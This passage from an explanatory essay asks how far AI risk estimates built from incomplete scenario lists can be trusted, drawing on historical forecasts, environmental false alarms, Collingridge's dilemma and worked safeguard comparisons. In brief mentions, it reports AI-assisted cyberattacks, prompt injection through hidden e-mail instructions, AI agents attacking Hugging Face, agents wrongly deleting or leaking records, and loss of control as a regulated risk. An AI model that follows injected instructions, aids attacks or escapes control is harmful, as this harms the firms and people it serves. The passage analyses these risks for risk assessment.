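A fairer method is to collect many forecasts about one technology and check how they did. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, does this for forecasts made from 1876 until the Second World War. Elon University's summary of some of them includes predictions that the telephone would help democracy, let workers move out of the cities, and change politics, marketing and the way armies fight. The university notes that later forecasts about the internet were almost the same.

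A forecast that fits two technologies a century apart is probably too general to guide a safeguard. The forecast about cities is an example. Pool concluded that the telephone helped people move to the suburbs and also helped companies work in skyscrapers, which would otherwise have needed many messengers. Someone who predicted only one of these effects was right about it but missed the other.

Some forecasts were wrong. Journalists and reformers expected the telephone to defeat crime, though neither its developers nor police experts claimed it would. Bell did much better in an 1878 letter that described how a telephone company might operate. He understood the equipment and also had to think about who would pay for it. Pool was disappointed by how few serious forecasts of social effects he could find from historians and social scientists, so the failures of foresight partly reflect how few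 people tried to make forecasts.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has compiled the largest collection of neglected warnings. Its 2001 report has 14 case studies, on subjects such as asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

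In many of the studies, adequate information about the hazard existed often decades and sometimes more than a century before regulators acted. Warnings about asbestos began in 1898, but nobody systematically monitored workers' health, even though doctors at the time knew how. In the 1960s, a British committee anticipated many of the problems with giving antibiotics to farm animals, but regulators didn't follow up on its concerns until the 1990s. British officials cited the lack of evidence that cows could pass mad cow disease to their calves, but scientists didn't start testing this until 1989, three years after identifying the disease, and the tests eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

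The agency also describes harms that no one foresaw. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women, and it harmed their children years later. Tin compounds in ships' paint built up in animals at the top of the food chain. With CFCs, that makes three clear surprises in 14 studies, and the agency says that society-wide ignorance played a part in many of the 14. It says there is a "virtual certainty" that any risk assessment will miss something.

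The agency advises looking for properties that would make an unknown harm worse. Before 1974 nobody could have listed ozone loss as a scenario. But chemists knew that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so they could have worked out that any problem would last many years. The agency argues that rejecting chemicals that persist and build up in living things would make future surprises smaller. This is a way to prepare for unlisted scenarios without estimating their probability.

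The collection can't show how often people foresee harm, because its editors looked for cases with early warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume, says that most cases in both books are "false negatives," in which a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. Its chapters, including one on lead in gasoline by Needleman and Gee, came from topics that an editor chose with the help of advisers. Warnings and outcomes can combine in four ways:

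| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned in time | Asbestos, leaded gasoline | Saccharin |
| Nobody warned in time | CFCs, DES | Most ordinary products |

The case against enumeration depends on the share of serious harms in the left-hand column that arrived without a warning. Most of the agency's cases are in the same cell as asbestos and leaded gasoline.

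A list of warnings is little help if most of them are false, even if the right one is on it. Suppose commentators name 200 possible harms of a new technology and ten of them happen. Historians will find that somebody foresaw all ten, but at the time a warning picked at random from the list had only a 1 in 20 chance of coming true.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were false alarms: the 1976 US response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, and a US corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. The evidence for another third was still uncertain.

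The count of four false positives in 88 cases depends on a strict definition. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had proposed that a false positive requires government regulation and at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) in later evidence of no harm. The false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism led parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count because no government acted on it. There is also newer evidence on some cases the chapter lists as undecided. One is cancer from mobile phones. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

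Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that found a much higher share of false alarms. Mazur took 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 from another researcher's list, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. His sample began with warnings rather than complaints about regulation, so it is a better guide to how far to trust a new warning. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more often than those from officials or citizens' groups, while heavy news coverage made no difference. However, Mazur studied warnings that had already become national controversies, and most entries on a list of AI scenarios have not been tested in that way.

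Successful warnings make all these counts harder to interpret. According to edie, the agency saw the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived as a possible false alarm to study in future. Programmers around the world spent years repairing old software, and little went wrong. Someone who looks only at the result can't tell whether the danger was small or the repairs worked.

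### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that societies often act late because they don't know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it while they still can. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to people and institutions adapting to the technology, which gives many of them an interest in keeping it.

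Los Angeles smog fits the dilemma well, because the city had already grown up around the car by the time Haagen-Smit explained the smog. Leaded gasoline doesn't fit, because Henderson gave his warning while the fuel was new and a ban would have been fairly cheap. CFCs fit the first half better than the second. Nobody knew of the danger for over 40 years, but governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, only 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. CFCs were much easier to replace than the world's energy supply, because a small number of companies made them and could develop substitutes.

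Collingridge's remedies don't require anyone to predict the harm. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct when something goes wrong, keeping alternatives available, and making systems less sensitive to error. Many small units are easier to change than a few very large ones. The catalytic converter, which most new American cars had from 1975, is an example of a correction. It cleans the exhaust, so cities could reduce smog without giving up cars. Lead ruins the converter, so those cars also needed unleaded fuel.

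These remedies have costs, such as paying for an alternative that may never be needed. They also work badly against harm that is both sudden and permanent, because there is no time to learn from it.

### A forecast about AI, eight years later

The same test applies to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues. The report examined how people might misuse AI over roughly the next five years. OpenAI released its first GPT model four months later, so the report predates the language models that now dominate the field.

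Several of the report's predictions came true. It predicted that criminals would imitate people's voices and faces, and in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. It predicted that AI would automate much of the work of hacking, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing most of the work. It also predicted faked political recordings, and in January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in a primary. In each case the report described the kind of harm and much of the mechanism before the tools were widely used, although it couldn't specify which AI systems people would use.

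Prompt injection is the clearest gap in the report. It discussed attackers who deceive an AI system with altered images or corrupt its training data, but not hidden instructions in an ordinary e-mail, since no widely used model would have followed them then. The report also gave far more attention to faked videos of politicians than to sexual ones. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the faked videos it located online were pornographic. People had been sharing such videos since late 2017, so the report could have given this harm more weight without predicting any new technology.

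Other harms lay outside the report's subject because nobody intended them. Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was troubled by how readily its users confided in it. The attack on Hugging Face also had no human attacker. OpenAI failed to act on what its staff had noticed in May, which is the kind of institutional ignorance that the European Environment Agency describes.

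At least one of the report's scenarios, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a government ministry, does not seem to have happened by November 2026. The report gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether this attack was considered more likely than a fraudulent video call.

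## What can a risk estimate from an incomplete list be used for?

In the September 2026 paper on their workshop, Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods cover only part of the risk and so may produce only a lower-bound estimate, which the true risk should exceed. They think such an estimate can still help people find the main pathways to harm and compare ways of reducing it. They consider it less suitable for setting safety thresholds or assuring anyone that a system is safe, because those uses need an upper bound or a worst case.

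A risk estimate from an incomplete list is a lower bound, so it can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Suppose the firm with the e-mail agent will accept an expected loss of up to 250,000 dollars a year, and its event tree gives 101,500 dollars. If the missing scenarios add another 200,000 dollars a year, the true figure is 301,500 dollars and the firm is over its limit without knowing it. But if the tree alone had given 300,000 dollars, the firm would know it was over the limit, however many scenarios were missing.

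Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give examples of both kinds of claim. They hope risk models will let people say that if an AI model scores above some level on a benchmark, they are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed a billion dollars. Missing scenarios can't make that claim false, since they only add to the damage. The paper also cites an American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't show this with a lower bound, because any failure its engineers forgot could push the rate above the limit.

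### Comparing two safeguards

The firm can afford one of two equally priced improvements. A better filter would halve the number of malicious e-mails that get through. Training the reviewer of outgoing files would reduce the share of bad transfers the reviewer misses from one in four to one in five. According to the tree, the filter would cut the expected loss to $50,750 a year and the training to $81,600.

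The tree has no path for an agent that deletes records because it misread an ordinary request. Neither improvement would prevent such a deletion, and nobody at the firm knows how much one would cost.

| Yearly loss from deleted records (dollars) | Total with the better filter | Total with the trained reviewer | Advantage of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,750 | 81,600 | 30,850 |
| 100,000 | 150,750 | 181,600 | 30,850 |
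| 10 million | 10,050,750 | 10,081,600 | 30,850 |

The filter is the better choice in every row, although the total in the last row is almost 200 times the total in the first.

Now suppose the firm has overlooked a different scenario, in which the agent attaches another customer's records to a reply. This happens 0.4 times a year. Each leak that the reviewer misses costs 2 million dollars, and a leak that the reviewer catches costs nothing. The filter doesn't help, because nobody sent a malicious e-mail. The expected loss from wrong attachments is 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 million = 200,000 dollars a year with the present reviewer and 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 million = 160,000 dollars after training.

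| | Loss in the tree | Loss from wrong attachments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter | 50,750 | 200,000 | 250,750 |
| Trained reviewer | 81,600 | 160,000 | 241,600 |

The training is now the better choice by 9,150 dollars. In general, the order changes only if the missing scenarios favor the lower-ranked safeguard by more than the original gap between the two, which was 30,850 dollars here.

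The firm can't calculate how much the missing scenarios favor either safeguard, but it can ask which one would help against unlisted harm. The filter stops one kind of attack, while the reviewer can stop a bad file whatever caused the agent to send it. An incomplete list tends to undervalue general safeguards like the reviewer because it leaves out some of the harm they prevent. So if a general safeguard still ranks first, the ranking is probably right, but a narrow win for a specialized safeguard deserves less trust.

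| Use of the estimate | Is a lower bound enough? |
|---|---|
| Showing that a system exceeds a limit | Yes |
| Showing that a system stays within a limit | No |
| Ranking the listed pathways | Yes, but the worst pathway may be missing |
| Choosing between safeguards | Often, if the gap is large or the missing scenarios affect both equally |
| Setting the price of insurance | Only if the policy excludes unlisted causes |

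Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. They count it as a good sign if the models give different totals but rank the safeguards in the same order. But if every model leaves out the wrong attachments, all of them will rank the filter higher, and their agreement will be weak evidence. Weather forecasters combine models in a similar way, but they can check them against the next day's weather, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened.

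### How existing models choose their scenarios

Murray and colleagues build a risk model in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider range of risks.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps that must succeed, and the damage.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do, such as benchmark scores.
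5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times.

The first step leaves out whole scenarios. For cyberattacks, five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack make 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues discard the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favor those that have been common in the past or in which AI should help attackers most. They end up with nine scenarios in their companion study of cyberattacks. Each scenario stands for a class of similar attacks, and many of the 560 would hardly ever happen, so keeping only nine doesn't mean that 98 percent of the risk is missing.

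They admit that this selection is biased towards historically common scenarios. It could miss a new kind of attacker using a new method on a new target, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with AI-driven worms. They think the bias may be acceptable because their estimates look only 12 months ahead, and new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that time. Within a year of this argument, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows how soon a new kind of attacker can appear, but its known damage was modest, so it doesn't prove them wrong about how much of the risk comes from new kinds of attack.

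Routes can also be missing within a scenario. Each of the nine cyber models follows one attack path of at most 14 steps, all of which must succeed. A real attacker who fails at one step may try another way in. Engineers often allow for unlisted routes by adding a "leak", the chance of success by some route outside the model. With two listed routes whose chances of success are p₁ and p₂, the formula is

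P(success) = 1 − (1 − leak)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the two routes have chances of 10 and 20 percent, the total is 28 percent with no leak and 31.6 percent with a leak of 5 percent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero to keep their first models simple, and say they don't claim to have included every route. A leak accounts for unlisted routes to a single step, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row accounts for unlisted scenarios in the whole table.

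Adding detail to a risk model can make it less complete. An expert who estimates whether government hackers will get into a network can draw on experience of many methods, including some the expert wouldn't think to write down. Murray and colleagues point out that a model that splits this question into specific routes will inevitably miss some possibilities.

They also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. Before sending a model to a cybersecurity expert, they falsified three of its twelve probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it only tests whether a reviewer notices errors in the probabilities the model includes. A similar test of completeness would delete a step or a route and see whether the reviewer noticed.

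These estimates may not even be lower bounds, because some of the listed scenarios may be overestimated. The cyber models assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, and they leave out new defenses that companies might adopt in response. Both choices could make the figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because the experts estimated average damage, which may not take enough account of rare, enormous losses. For eight of the nine scenarios, language models playing experts estimated how much AI helps attackers. Because the figures could be wrong in either direction, they are safer for comparisons than for deciding whether the risk is below a limit.

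Murray and colleagues do not estimate total risk, because credible estimates required so much detail that they had to cover fewer scenarios. They propose applying thresholds to single scenarios instead. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a billion dollars of damage a year from some category of attack, and assessors believe that one modeled scenario accounts for a tenth of it. The limit for that scenario is then 100 million dollars. If the scenario accounts for only a fiftieth, 100 million dollars of damage from it means 5 billion from the whole category. Regulators therefore can't set the limit reliably without knowing what share of the risk the scenario covers, and that share is uncertain.

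### Requirements that need no probability

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) looks at how five industries use risk models. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. Nuclear plants must withstand a set of severe accidents chosen in advance, and probabilistic studies then cover thousands of other accident sequences. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, so it doesn't use probability estimates for certification.

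Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with fixed requirements for outcomes too severe to accept and probabilities for the rest. Nobody would then have to prove that a catastrophe is rare by adding up the probabilities in an incomplete list of scenarios.

But a fixed requirement can also depend on a list of accidents. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, so its ability to climb on one engine didn't help. (The pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived.) Touzet and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI, because developers can't settle on a stable set of accidents to design for, so they call for research into AI systems that developers can prove to be safe.

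They argue that for some harms the probability must be zero. No proof can fully guarantee that, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model under conditions the proof didn't cover. Still, requirements that limit what a system can do, such as barring the e-mail agent from sending anything outside the firm, depend less on a list of scenarios than requirements to survive particular events do.

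### Reporting ignorance without a single number

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who co-wrote the workshop paper, published a brief in 2026 on quantifying uncertainty without probability. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. The visible sides show 2, 4 and 6, and each hidden side could show any number from 1 to 6. The chance of rolling a 6 is at least one in six, because one visible side shows it, and at most four in six, because all three hidden sides might also be sixes. The width of that range reflects how much is unknown about the die.

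Someone who has to give a single probability might assume that a hidden side is equally likely to show any of the six numbers. The chance of a 6 is then 1/6 + (1/2 × 1/6) = 1/4. A twelve-sided die with three sixes and no hidden sides also gives 1/4, but only with the first die would a gambler pay to see more before betting.

Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s, makes this distinction precise. The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes. Weight that the evidence can't assign to one outcome stays on the whole set. For any event A,

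- support for A = the weight on sets that lie entirely within A
- upper limit for A = the weight on all sets that overlap with A

Suppose an assessor of an AI model puts a weight of 0.02 on "severe harm" and 0.90 on "no severe harm", and can't assign the remaining 0.08 to either. The report would give the risk as 2 to 10 percent. If the legal limit were 5 percent, neither a developer trying to prove that the model is safe enough nor a regulator trying to prove that it isn't could succeed with this estimate. The outcome would therefore depend on which of them had the burden of proof. A single figure of 6 percent would hide this by making the risk look narrowly over the limit.

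Carpenter and colleagues' objection, that analysts can't assign probabilities to catastrophes nobody has imagined, is weaker here because "severe harm" and "no severe harm" together cover every possibility. But somebody still has to choose the 0.08, with as little evidence as an assessor filling in an "other" row. If the evidence is very weak, the honest range might be 2 to 90 percent, and a regulator could learn little from it except that more research is needed. Murray and colleagues say that methods of this kind represent ignorance clearly but can require a lot of computation. They chose Bayesian networks for their own models.

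### Does the law require a complete list?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers also have to look for other large-scale risks. For each risk, they write scenarios, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity in numbers or words.

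Under the Code, a developer needs an appropriate number of scenarios, not all of them. But to decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer needs an upper bound on the total risk. The Code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment. A tenfold margin on a risk estimate would be enough if the missing scenarios carried at most nine times the risk of the listed ones. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and there is little evidence for choosing one.

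California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

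SB 53 doesn't require a complete list either. The word "foreseeable" excludes scenarios that nobody could have anticipated, and "single incident" excludes harm that builds up gradually. A developer could still face hard questions about what it should have foreseen. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

A law requiring a complete list could not be enforced, because no inspector could confirm that nothing was missing. Jackson and colleagues find that there is no objective test even for a *sufficient* set of scenarios, including in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogs of attacks. Inspectors can more easily check whether a developer keeps its list up to date. Workshop participants wanted developers to record the assumptions behind each number. They also wanted developers to revise the risk model not only at fixed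 dates but whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

### Should regulation use these estimates at all?

Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, argued in 2024 that regulation shouldn't rest on risk estimates when so much about AI is uncertain. Her argument rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player faces risk because the possible results and their odds are known, while someone starting a new kind of business faces uncertainty because no record of similar cases supplies the odds. On this view, regulators shouldn't treat AI like roulette, because nobody has the odds.

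The list's incompleteness is a strong objection to approving a model because its estimated risk is one in a million, since almost any allowance for missing scenarios would be much larger than that. The objection is much weaker against other uses, because a regulator doesn't need to know the total risk to act when the risk from the listed scenarios alone exceeds a limit, to require whichever safeguard ranks first by a wide margin, or to impose fixed requirements.

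Doing without estimates wouldn't remove the guesswork either. A regulator who bans a model, permits it or waits for more evidence is still assuming something about how likely harm is, and others can't easily challenge that assumption unless it is written down. Murray and colleagues argue similarly that publishing their uncertain figures lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. In their study, nine cybersecurity experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed.

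The reply doesn't fully answer Howell's worry, because an estimate published for comparing safeguards can later be treated as proof of safety. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. A regulator could require developers to state whether each figure is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues list methods for determining this among their research priorities, so for now the label would depend largely on the developer's judgment.
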